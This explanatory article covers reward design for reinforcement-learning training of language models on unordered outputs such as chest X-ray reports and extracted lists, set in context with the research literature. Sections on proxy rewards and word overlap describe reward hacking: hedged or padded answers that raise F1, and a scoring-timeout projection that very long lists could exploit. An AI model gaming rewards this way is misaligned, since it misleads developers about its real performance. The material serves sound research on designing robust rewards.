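# Rewards for Training Language Models on Unordered, Open-Ended Text, and What Happens When They Are Over-Optimised

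## How does reinforcement learning train a model to write?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of existing text. They then train it further to make it useful, in a phase called post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes something, a scoring procedure gives the result a number, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

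How well this works depends on the score. A sum is easy to score because it has one right answer, and a programming exercise is easy because the code either passes a test or fails it. Much useful writing is harder to score because it consists of items that could come in any order and in many wordings, such as a radiology report, a list of the drugs in a patient's file, or an answer that makes six separate points. Researchers have built a range of scores for such text. Training on them has improved some models but made others write worse even as their scores rose.

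*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate reference outputs token by token. Preference tuning trains it against a learned judge, a second model that predicts which outputs people like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program, such as a unit test, an exact-match check or an F1 score.

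Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before reinforcement learning, and it works less well when the order of the content doesn't matter. If the reference lists four findings, SFT raises the probability of listing them in that order and gives no credit for the same findings in another order. A reward can score both orders equally, but only if it is designed to.

### Policy, prompt, output, reward, update

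The vocabulary comes from older work on machines that act in an environment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, introduces it with a thermostat. The thermostat observes the room's temperature and switches the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that picks "on" or "off" at each temperature. The policy is random at first and gradually becomes sensible through trial and error.

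For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which defines a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. The prompt is the model's input, such as a question or an X-ray image with an instruction to describe it. An output is one complete text sampled from that distribution. Because the model draws each token at random according to its probability, the same prompt can produce different outputs. The reward is a number for the whole output. The update is a small change to the model's parameters that makes outputs with higher rewards more likely.

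Lambert points out several differences from the thermostat. The policy can already write well when training starts, whereas the thermostat's policy starts by switching at random. An episode is usually a single output, with no next state. The reward normally covers the entire text, so a hundred-token report gets a single number that doesn't show which tokens earned it.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

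A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so training needs a baseline to compare each reward with. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an earlier and widely used algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. Its baseline is the average reward of several outputs the policy writes for the same prompt.

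One round goes like this:

1. Take a prompt and sample a group of G outputs from the current policy.
2. Compute a reward r_i for each output i.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / std, where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.
4. Change the parameters so that the tokens of outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and those of outputs with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
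5. Go on to new prompts with the updated policy.

If four outputs receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first output more probable and the last one less probable, and the two in the middle have no effect.

Group sizes vary a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report on a reasoning model, used 16.

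GRPO also limits how much one batch of outputs can change the policy. For each token, it divides the new probability by the old one and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1. Once the ratio for a token in a good output passes the top of that band, making the token more probable doesn't increase the training objective any further until the policy samples new outputs.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derived the method and showed that the advantages in a group of outputs always sum to zero. If every output gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, this happens whenever the outputs are all right or all wrong.

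Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as in the example above. A difference of a hundredth, which may be pure noise in the scoring, then has as much influence as a difference of three tenths. The division also gives more weight to rare successes. If one output in sixteen is correct, its advantage is 3.87, but if half the outputs are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out. Hard prompts with only a few successes then count for less, though they may be the ones worth learning from.

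GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. Mishra and colleagues point out that it assigns credit between outputs but not within them, so it reinforces filler as much as the decisive step. If a report with three correct findings and one false one beats its group's average, the false sentence becomes more probable along with the correct ones. Training can separate them only over many samples, in which the false sentence also appears in worse reports.

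GRPO does not need a right-or-wrong reward. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, applied it with the same advantage formula to long free-form answers, in groups of four. They argue that the algorithm suits such text because it can use any scalar score, and that the hard part is finding one that separates good answers from bad ones.

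### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Most versions of this training include a second term, which discourages the policy from moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] over outputs y sampled from π

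Here π is the current policy, π_ref the reference model and x the prompt. The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows when the policy often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. An output that is ten thousand times as probable under the policy as under the reference model enters the average as 9.2, the natural logarithm of ten thousand. Training maximises the reward term minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

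The penalty is optional, and its strength varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. The first model in *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy, which loosened the constraint further. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some methods drop the penalty to encourage exploration, at the risk of drift and forgetting. The paper also proves that when the reference model is imperfect, the ordinary penalty keeps the policy's overall rate of correct answers below what it could otherwise reach.

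*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty on models that read images as well as text. The model without the penalty learned faster and was ahead on reasoning tasks for most of the run. Later its reasoning declined while that of the model with the penalty kept improving, so a short run can make the penalty seem only to hinder learning. The model with the penalty also did consistently better on general benchmarks.

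### Four reports on one X-ray

Chest X-ray reports show plainly what is hard about scoring unordered text. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, a paper on training models to write such reports, observe that the findings are often independent of one another and may appear in an arbitrary order. Take a reference report with four of them:

"The heart size is normal. There is a small left pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax. There is an opacity in the right lower lobe."

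A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax is air in the same space, which can make the lung collapse. An opacity is a pale patch on the image that may point to pneumonia, among other things. Now suppose that a model produces these four candidates for the same image:

| Candidate | Text | Difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A | "There is an opacity in the right lower lobe. There is no pneumothorax. The heart size is normal. There is a small left pleural effusion." | Same sentences, different order |
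| B | "The heart size is normal. There is no pneumothorax. There is an opacity in the right lower lobe." | Omits the effusion |
| C | "The heart size is normal. There is no left pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax. There is an opacity in the right lower lobe." | Denies the effusion |
| D | "The heart size is normal. The heart size is normal. The heart size is normal. The heart size is normal." | One finding, four times |

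A radiologist would prefer A, which is as good as the reference because the order carries no diagnostic meaning. B comes next because everything in it is true, but it leaves out a finding the patient's doctor needs. C is worse than B because a doctor who reads it would wrongly conclude that someone looked for fluid and found none. D contains no false sentences but is useless, since it omits both abnormalities and makes the patient look healthy. Radiologists would agree that A is best and B second, but could reasonably disagree over whether C or D is more dangerous.

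Mathematically, the reference is close to a set. *Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning* (Jurewicz and Derczynski, 2021) defines a set as a collection of distinct elements without a canonical order, and calls a function permutation invariant if reordering the elements never changes its value. A permutation-invariant reward therefore gives A the same score as the reference. Because the elements of a set are distinct, D's four sentences count as one if D is read strictly as a set, whereas a score based on the number of sentences would count all four.

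Many other tasks have this structure. A model may have to list the people and companies in a news article, extract the facts from a contract, propose keyphrases for a scientific paper, or name the diagnoses that fit a set of symptoms. Long answers with many separate points also have this structure, but less clearly, because Li and colleagues count coherence among the qualities of a good long answer, and coherence depends partly on order.

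### Comparing two lists, and two sentences

If the items are short and standard, such as drug names, a program can compare two lists by counting. Precision is the share of the output's items that are correct. Recall is the share of the reference's items that the output contains. Suppose that the reference names four drugs, and that the output names five, three of them correctly. Precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. F1 combines the two:

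F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this case it is 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. An output with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. A model therefore cannot score well by naming one safe item or by naming everything it can think of.

Counting requires deciding which items match, and whole sentences rarely match word for word. "The heart is not enlarged" and "The heart size is normal" report the same finding with few words in common. Sentence embeddings allow sentences to be compared by meaning instead. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a separate neural network called an encoder computes from a sentence. The encoder is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Gulluk and colleagues compute one embedding per sentence with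 a ready-made encoder, which they keep frozen so that training the policy does not change how its output is measured.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Gulluk and colleagues convert it to a distance between 0 and 1 using (1 − cos)/2, so a similarity of 0.8 becomes a distance of 0.1. The distance therefore depends on which sentences the encoder gives similar vectors. The sentence about the effusion in candidate C is the reference sentence with "a small" changed to "no". An encoder that represents a sentence's topic more than its truth would put the two close together.

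### The score and the goal behind it

A proxy reward is a computable score that training optimises in place of the true reward, which is what the designers want. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it more precisely as a score that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, typically the one that training starts from.

The intended objective is what the designers want from the output, here a correct and complete report. They usually cannot measure it during training, because a radiologist would have to read every sample, and a run on the scale of the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* produces more than five million samples (512 per step for 10,400 steps).

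Over-optimisation means continuing to optimise a proxy reward after the intended objective has stopped improving or begun to decline. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. In over-optimisation, a better score on the measure no longer indicates progress toward the goal.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task better. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its cameras.

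Authors use the term "reward hacking" differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which covers any case in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward, whether or not it involves anything like a trick. In the narrower sense used here, hacking is one cause of over-optimisation.

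DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules instead of learned reward models to train on reasoning tasks, because it had found learned reward models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale runs. In mathematics, a rule can compare the final number with the known answer, but a chest X-ray report has no final number to compare.

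## Why does exact match fail, and what does partial credit for overlapping words fix?

An exact-match reward is 1 if the output equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Scoring programs usually normalise both texts first. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing such programs, shows the usual steps: convert to lower case, delete punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapse extra spaces. "Greenwich Palace." and "the Greenwich palace" then count as the same answer.

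The four X-ray reports, candidates A, B, C and D, all still score 0 on exact match after normalisation, even though A contains every sentence of the reference. If these four made up a GRPO group, their advantages would all be zero, so the reward would give the policy no learning signal.

Candidate A fails because of the order of its findings. Four findings can come in 24 orders and six findings in 720, and exact match accepts only one. It also rejects acceptable changes in wording. If each of the four findings has just two acceptable wordings, there are 16 ways to phrase the report in any given order, which makes 384 equally good reports in all. One of them gets a reward of 1 and the other 383 get 0. For short answers, developers can store several accepted versions, and NVIDIA recommends keeping legitimate aliases with the reference data, but a report has too many acceptable versions to list.

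### How often does a group contain a match?

Rejecting good outputs does more harm when few of them match the reference by chance. Suppose that one output in a hundred matches. A group of eight then has a 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%, chance of containing at least one match. In the other 92% of groups, all eight rewards are 0, so every advantage is zero. The developers pay to generate those groups, but they don't change the policy.

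Larger groups help, at a price:

| Chance that one output matches | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every prompt is equally hard. If the policy averaged one success in a hundred by always succeeding on a few easy prompts and never on the rest, no group would contain both a success and a failure.

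Mishra and colleagues see a benefit in this, because GRPO automatically concentrates on prompts at the edge of the policy's ability. Developers can also select such prompts in advance. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, sampled 256 answers to each training question. They kept questions that the model answered correctly 2.5% to 10% of the time from their harder source, and 2.5% to 50% of the time from their easier one. Training on the remaining 5,512 questions improved the results further. This selection works when there are enough prompts that the model occasionally answers correctly, but a set of prompts for long reports may contain almost none under exact match.

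### Counting shared words

The simplest repair is to give partial credit for the words that the output shares with the reference. This is the F1 score from the comparison of drug lists, with words in place of drugs. If the output has g words, the reference has t words and they share c, the formula simplifies to:

F1 = 2c / (g + t)

Implementations differ in how they treat repeated words. Wan and colleagues compare sets of words, so repeating a word doesn't change the score. Other programs count every occurrence, but a word can match only as many times as it appears in the reference, so extra repetitions lower precision. The word scores below use the second method.

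Cover exact match relaxes the rule in another way. It asks only that the reference answer appear somewhere in the output:

cover exact match = 1 if the normalised output contains a normalised reference answer, and 0 otherwise

One of the test questions that Wan and colleagues print asks for the author of the Gemma Doyle Trilogy, who is Libba Bray. The rules treat possible answers like this:

| Output | Exact match | Cover exact match | Word F1 |
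|---|---|---|---|
| "Libba Bray" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "It is Libba Bray" | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Bray" | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "Libba Bray, Philip Pullman, Suzanne Collins or Holly Black" | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| "Not Libba Bray" | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

Cover exact match accepts a full sentence that contains the reference answer, but it also gives full marks to a list of guesses that includes the answer and to a sentence that denies it. F1 gives the list a lower score because most of its words are wrong. Neither rule accounts for how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence.

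F1 addresses the shortage of signal because eight wrong answers rarely all share the same number of words with the reference, so their rewards differ and GRPO can rank them. F1 also ignores word order, since it only counts words.

### What happened when search agents trained on these rewards

Most of the direct comparisons come from search agents, which are language models that query a search engine and read the results to answer a question. The answers are usually a name, a date or a number, so the experiments provide better evidence about sparse rewards than about long texts. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on the live web, using word-level F1 as the reward and giving −1 to any output in the wrong format. They chose F1 because their reference answers were short, and wrote that long answers may need a more sophisticated reward.

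R1-Searcher, another 2025 agent, included an early test of exact match against F1 as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a side experiment in which F1 did better, run once per reward on a model with seven billion parameters.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, trained agents with a language model standing in for the search engine. In preliminary experiments with an exact-match reward, their policy wrote excessively long answers, which raised the chance of including the right one, so they switched to F1. But strict equality cannot reward length, because adding a single word to a correct answer lowers its score from 1 to 0. Long answers score better only if the program accepts any output that contains the reference, as cover exact match does. The paper defines exact match as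 equality after normalisation for evaluation, but does not give the matching rule used in training. This is probably better evidence against cover exact match than against exact match.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found a result that favours exact match over F1 as a reward. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on Search-R1, a widely copied recipe for search agents that originally rewards only exact match. Across seven question sets, the larger model's average exact-match score was 0.422 after training on exact match and 0.391 after training on F1. The model trained on exact match scored higher even on F1, at 0.496 against 0.471.

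The model trained with the F1 reward did worse than the exact-match model because it answered fewer questions as training went on. Its overall score dropped sharply, but its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues attribute the missing answers to the reward, which gives 0 for both a missing answer and a wrong one. They subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the model never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. With these penalties, the F1 model scored 0.429, slightly above the exact-match model, which had trained without them.

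Their explanation of the collapse is incomplete. Exact match also gives 0 to both a missing answer and a wrong one, and it encourages trying less than F1 does, because a near miss earns nothing. Something else must have made the F1 run more likely to collapse. Answers under F1 were about 18% longer early in training, but Xu and colleagues do not show how that would lead the model to stop answering.

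Jayadas and colleagues got the opposite result with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They used GRPO with groups of five and trained on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking two to four facts. They compared three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference. They ran each reward three times, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the sampling of outputs.

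The exact-match reward came last at every seed in a comparison of the best checkpoints from the first 180 steps. The table shows this study's averages beside those of Xu and colleagues. Every figure is the share of answers that match exactly, averaged over the same seven question sets. The two studies differ in training data and much else, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study and model | Trained on exact match | Trained on F1 | Trained on F1 with a penalty or floor |
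|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.429 |
| Xu and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.321 |
| Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.271 | 0.305 | 0.307 |

The small model scored 0.092 before training, so it improved a great deal with all three rewards. Exact match came last at every seed, but the ranking is still uncertain. If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last at all three seeds with a probability of 1 in 27, or about 0.037, and the probability that any one of the three rewards would do so is 0.11. Jayadas and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report the score. Exact match may also just be slower to improve the model. In the one run that continued for a full pass through the data, its score rose from 0.249 to 0.318, which is above F1 with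 the floor (0.309) but below plain F1 (0.352).

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that too many groups had identical rewards. Early in training, about 4.5% of outputs were exact matches, so at most about a fifth of groups of five would contain one. The exact-match runs also had the smallest parameter updates, as one would expect if most groups contributed nothing. But the researchers did not record how much rewards varied within each group, so this remains a hypothesis.

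Much of the poor performance here also came from unfinished answers. On questions that required several facts, the model trained on exact match failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. All three models did best when they finished after two searches, and among those attempts the exact-match model was slightly the most accurate. Unfinished answers were therefore a problem under F1 in one study and under exact match in the other. Jayadas and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what triggers the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw. Differences in model size and training algorithm could both matter, since PPO does not take its baseline from the group.

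The safest lesson is that a missing answer should score lower than a wrong one under any matching rule. DeepResearcher does this by giving −1 for bad format, which includes any output without a marked answer.

The floor also has a drawback. At one seed, F1 with the floor reached the highest training reward of the three (0.358) but the lowest peak exact-match rate during training (20.5%), because well-formed wrong answers earned 0.1 each.

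### What word overlap misses

Wan and colleagues compared F1 with a judge model's verdicts on 1,176 question-answer pairs and found that F1 can score wrong answers too high and right answers too low. A birthday of June 16, 1909 scores 0.67 when the right date is June 16, 1911. When the question is who makes the decisions in an autocracy, "autocrat" scores 0 against the reference "one person", though both are right. "1,472 kilometres" also scores 0 against the reference "1472 km". If the program deleted the comma before comparing the words, as NVIDIA's does, the number would match and the score would rise to 0.50.

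The agent did substantially better when it was trained with a cheap judge model in place of F1. This judge and the one that marked the final test agreed on 97.6% of answers, so the new reward measured almost the same thing as the test.

Longer texts give word overlap more room to go wrong. The four X-ray reports score as follows, with the advantages they would receive as a GRPO group:

| Candidate | Exact match | Word F1 | Advantage under F1 |
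|---|---|---|---|
| A: same sentences, reordered | 0 | 1.00 | +0.88 |
| B: omits the effusion | 0 | 0.84 | +0.18 |
| C: denies the effusion | 0 | 0.94 | +0.62 |
| D: one finding, four times | 0 | 0.40 | −1.68 |

F1 gets A and D right, which exact match could not do. But it scores C, the false denial, above B, the omission, so training would reinforce C more than three times as strongly as B. C scores well because it uses nearly all the words of the reference, and only one of its own 24 words, the extra "no", fails to match.

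Word overlap also gives too little credit to correct answers that use different words. Against the reference "The heart size is normal", the accurate paraphrase "The heart is not enlarged" scores 0.60, lower than the 0.80 for the contradiction "The heart size is abnormal".

F1 also ignores which finding a word belongs to. Swapping "a" and "no" in the two middle sentences of the reference gives "There is no small left pleural effusion. There is a pneumothorax." The report now wrongly rules out the fluid and reports a possible lung collapse, but its F1 is still 1.00. Swapping "left" and "right" puts both abnormalities on the wrong side of the body, and F1 again stays at 1.00. A score that compares the reports finding by finding can at least keep each word with its own finding.

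### Where exact match remains the better choice

These failures matter more in training than in evaluation, because training makes high-scoring mistakes more frequent. F1 gives a policy many ways to raise its score slightly without being right. Suppose a model gives left pleural effusion and right pleural effusion a 50% probability each. If it names one side, it scores 1.00 half the time and 0.67 the other half, averaging 0.83. If it writes "left right pleural effusion", it scores 0.86 every time. Under exact match, naming one side scores 0.5 on average and the nonsensical hedge scores 0.

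In general, adding a word to an output raises its expected F1 whenever the chance that the word matches is greater than half the current F1. An output with an F1 of 0.60 gains from any word that has more than a 30% chance of being in the reference. Under strict exact match, a policy gains nothing from padding a correct answer, hedging it or getting close.

NVIDIA advises developers to start with the narrowest rule that accepts every valid answer. That means exact match for closed sets such as multiple-choice letters, normalised match where only formatting varies, a numerical tolerance for decimals and an algebra checker for formulas. NVIDIA recommends graded similarity only for tasks where correctness is a matter of degree, such as translation.

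Exact match can still give undeserved rewards. A model that guesses among four letters is right a quarter of the time. The program that extracts the answer can also make mistakes, and NVIDIA warns that a loose search pattern may match a stray letter in the prose instead of the model's choice. NVIDIA recommends recording separately whether the program found an answer and whether that answer matched. These records would also have shown the collapse that Xu and colleagues reported as it happened.

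Even a radiology report contains some values of this closed kind. For example, an effusion is on the left, the right or both sides. Exact match works well for scoring that value once a program has identified the finding it describes.

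## How is a list of items scored when order does not matter?

Rewards that ignore the order of a list are older than GRPO. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforced Sequence-to-Set Model for Multi-Label Classification*, trained a model to attach several topic labels to a text. They added reinforcement learning with F1 over the labels as the reward, so that the model would not be tied to one label order. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Keyphrase Generation via Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Rewards*, addressed models that list too few keyphrases for a document. Their reward is recall while the output has fewer keyphrases than the reference, and F1 after that. A wrong guess therefore lowers the score only if the list already has as many keyphrases as the reference.

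A list can be scored by counting matching items instead of matching words. In the four X-ray reports, each sentence is an item, and two items match only if they are identical. If an output has n items, the reference has m, and S items match, F1 is 2S / (n + m). Candidate A scores 1.00, B (which omits the effusion) 0.86, C (which denies it) 0.75 and D 0.25. Word F1 ranked C above B because C's false sentence shares words with the true one. Item F1 gives no credit for those shared words, but it also gives none for an accurate paraphrase.

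### Soft F1, step by step

Soft F1 gives partial credit to items that are similar but not identical:

1. Compute a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of an output item and a reference item. The result is a matrix with a row for each output item and a column for each reference item.
2. Pair the items so that none appears in more than one pair and the total similarity is as high as possible.
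3. Add up the similarities of the chosen pairs to get S. A pair with a similarity of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a correct item, a "soft true positive".
4. Divide S by n for soft precision and by m for soft recall. Their harmonic mean is again 2S / (n + m).

Suppose that a model outputs two items, p1 and p2, and that the reference contains g1 and g2:

| | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
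| p2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Greedy matching repeatedly takes the most similar remaining pair. It joins p1 to g1 for 0.9, which leaves p2 with g2 for 0.1, for a total of 1.0 and a soft F1 of 2 × 1.0 / 4 = 0.5. The best assignment joins p1 to g2 and p2 to g1, for a total of 1.6 and a soft F1 of 0.8. If the model adds a third item that resembles nothing in the reference, the total stays at 1.6 but the score falls to 2 × 1.6 / 5 = 0.64.

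Trying every assignment becomes impractical as lists grow, since two lists of ten items allow 3,628,800 of them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment in time roughly proportional to the cube of the list length. Greedy matching, which repeatedly takes the most similar remaining pair, is faster and always reaches at least half the best total similarity, because each pair it takes blocks at most two pairs from the best assignment, and neither of those is more similar than the pair it took.

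An error of up to half the best total is large for a reward. Suppose that another output in the same GRPO group has two items, each with a similarity of 0.6 to a different reference item and 0 to the other. Its soft F1 is 0.6 under either method. Greedy matching ranks it above the output in the table, while optimal matching ranks it below, so the two methods would train the policy to prefer different outputs. Greedy matching can also reward a model for making an item worse. If the similarity of p1 and g1 in the table drops from 0.9 to 0.7, greedy matching finds the better assignment and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Under optimal matching, lowering a similarity never raises the score.

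### Does the better pairing help in training?

*STAR-OPD* (Sun, Ma and Yu, 2026) compares the two methods on product reviews. Each item the model extracts has four fields: a target ("zipper"), an aspect from a fixed list (hardware quality), the words of the opinion ("got stuck") and a sentiment (negative). Reviews in the main dataset contain six items on average. The paper trains a small model on its own outputs without using GRPO. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of a larger teacher model, more strongly on outputs with a high reward.

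The small model reached an F1 of 0.747 with Hungarian matching in the reward, 0.735 with greedy matching, and 0.716 with no reward, so using greedy matching lost over a third of the gain. Worse pairings seem at least as likely a cause of this drop as sensitivity to order, though Sun and colleagues take it as evidence that ignoring order matters. Greedy matching also ignores order except when it breaks ties, although ties are common here because their similarity score is the share of three fields that agree and can take only four values.

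*ImagineAgent* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for a model that lists who is doing what to which object in a photograph. Removing the Hungarian step from the reward lowered the detection score from 36.76 to 34.75. However, the paper gives the full model's score as 32.84 in another comparison on the same dataset. The two-point drop is weak evidence because the full model's two reported scores differ by about four points.

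### Does training on one score improve another?

Soft F1 needs a similarity score for every pair of items, and the measures that need the least compute do not take meaning into account. *Web-Scale Script-Based SCRIBES* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a measure is good enough. The model sees one web page and writes a program, which then runs on other pages of the same site. The program extracts facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "Eiffel Tower, height, 330 metres". The reward is the soft F1 of the extracted triples, averaged over all the pages. The similarity of two triples depends only on how many characters they share.

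For the final test, a judge model decided whether each matched pair of triples agreed. Using the judge during training would have required many calls to a large model, so training used the character-based score instead. The two scores correlated at 0.957 across ten systems that had not trained on either.

Despite that correlation, the character-based F1 was between 8 and 20 points higher than the judge's. One system led another by 9 points on the character-based F1 (39.6 against 30.4) but by only 1.5 points on the judge's (20.9 against 19.4). The correlation also doesn't cover models trained to raise the character-based F1, which might have learned to write triples that look right but are wrong.

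In this case the judge's score rose too. It went from 19.4 with prompting alone to 28.1 after training for a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 8.0 to 19.9 for one with 14 billion. Liu and colleagues then continued training on unannotated pages, using another model's extractions as the reference. The best such extractor reached an F1 of only about 40 against human annotations, yet the larger model improved again, to 33.2. Training on these noisy references from the start did not help.

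Leaving unseen pages out of the reward mattered more than using a crude similarity measure. When the reward scored programs only on the page the model had seen, they did 1.2 points better on that page and 7.2 points worse on the others, even though the prompt still asked for a program that would work on all the pages.

The training reward used greedy matching because some pages contain too many facts for the exact method. If scoring took longer than 60 seconds, the program projected the total from the average similarity of the pairs found so far. Greedy matching finds the best pairs first, so a projection made partway through would be too high. A policy could in principle exploit this with very long lists, although the extra items would also lower its precision.

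Boxes on an image are another kind of item without a natural order. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to write chest X-ray reports and to mark where a finding or body part lies. They scored the marked boxes with a Hungarian-matched soft F1. The similarity of two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

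The test used a stricter rule, under which a box is correct only if its overlap with a reference box exceeds 0.5. A reward with that threshold would give every box with an overlap between 0.1 and 0.45 a score of 0, whereas the soft score ranks them. These are the test scores (mean average precision, in per cent) before and after reinforcement learning, for a general model and for RadVLM, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on X-rays:

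| What the model had to locate | General model, before | General model, after | RadVLM, before | RadVLM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body | 11.1 | 79.0 | 82.1 | 84.5 |
| Abnormalities | 5.1 | 36.0 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Phrases from reports (MS-CXR) | 19.0 | 79.4 | 84.6 | 87.9 |
| Phrases from reports (PadChest-GR) | 10.7 | 55.3 | 59.0 | 63.0 |

Every score rose, even though the test differed from the reward. The general model gained far more than the fine-tuned model, but still finished below the fine-tuned model's starting point on all four tests. Part of the general model's gain probably came from learning the conventions for drawing boxes in these datasets.

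Implementations of this reward should divide by the full list lengths. Another common formula for F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are true positives, false positives and false negatives. With that formula, if only unmatched boxes count as false, a single matched box with an overlap of 0.6 gets 1.2 / 1.2, a perfect score.

The results are less encouraging when two scores measure different aspects of the same output. *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to translate software manuals together with their markup, the tags that define headings, links and buttons. These tags organise each document into a tree of nodes. One of the rewards, TreeSim, counts the edits needed to turn the output's tree into the reference's, divides by the number of nodes in the larger tree, and subtracts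 the result from 1. Another, Node-chrF, scores each pair of corresponding nodes by the short character sequences their text shares, and gives 0 if their tags differ.

Training with TreeSim as the reward raised the share of documents with exactly the right structure by an average of 3.69 percentage points, or about seven of the 190 test documents. It also produced the highest TreeSim score in all four translation directions. Training with Node-chrF as the reward produced the highest Node-chrF score in every direction except English to Japanese, where the score fell from 59.77 before reinforcement learning to 59.26. Although Node-chrF also depends on the tags, training on it slightly lowered TreeSim in two directions.

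Song and colleagues conclude that the best way to improve a metric is to use it as the reward. This is hard to do when no program can compute the intended objective. They also tried rewarding any output with valid markup, whether or not it resembled the reference, and both the translation and the structure got worse.

Node-chrF pairs nodes by their position, so a node missing near the top shifts every later pair. Pairing by position suits a manual whose layout must stay the same, but in a list of findings it would penalise a single early omission several times. Another version, used for evaluation, pairs nodes with the Hungarian algorithm.

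### What should the total be divided by?

Once the program has the matched total, it has to account for the lengths of the two lists. Suppose it scores three outputs against a reference list of four items. The short output has only one item, which is correct. The medium one has four items, three of them correct. The long one has all four correct items and four useless ones.

| Divide the matched total by | Short | Medium | Long |
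|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reference (recall) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Length of the output (precision) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
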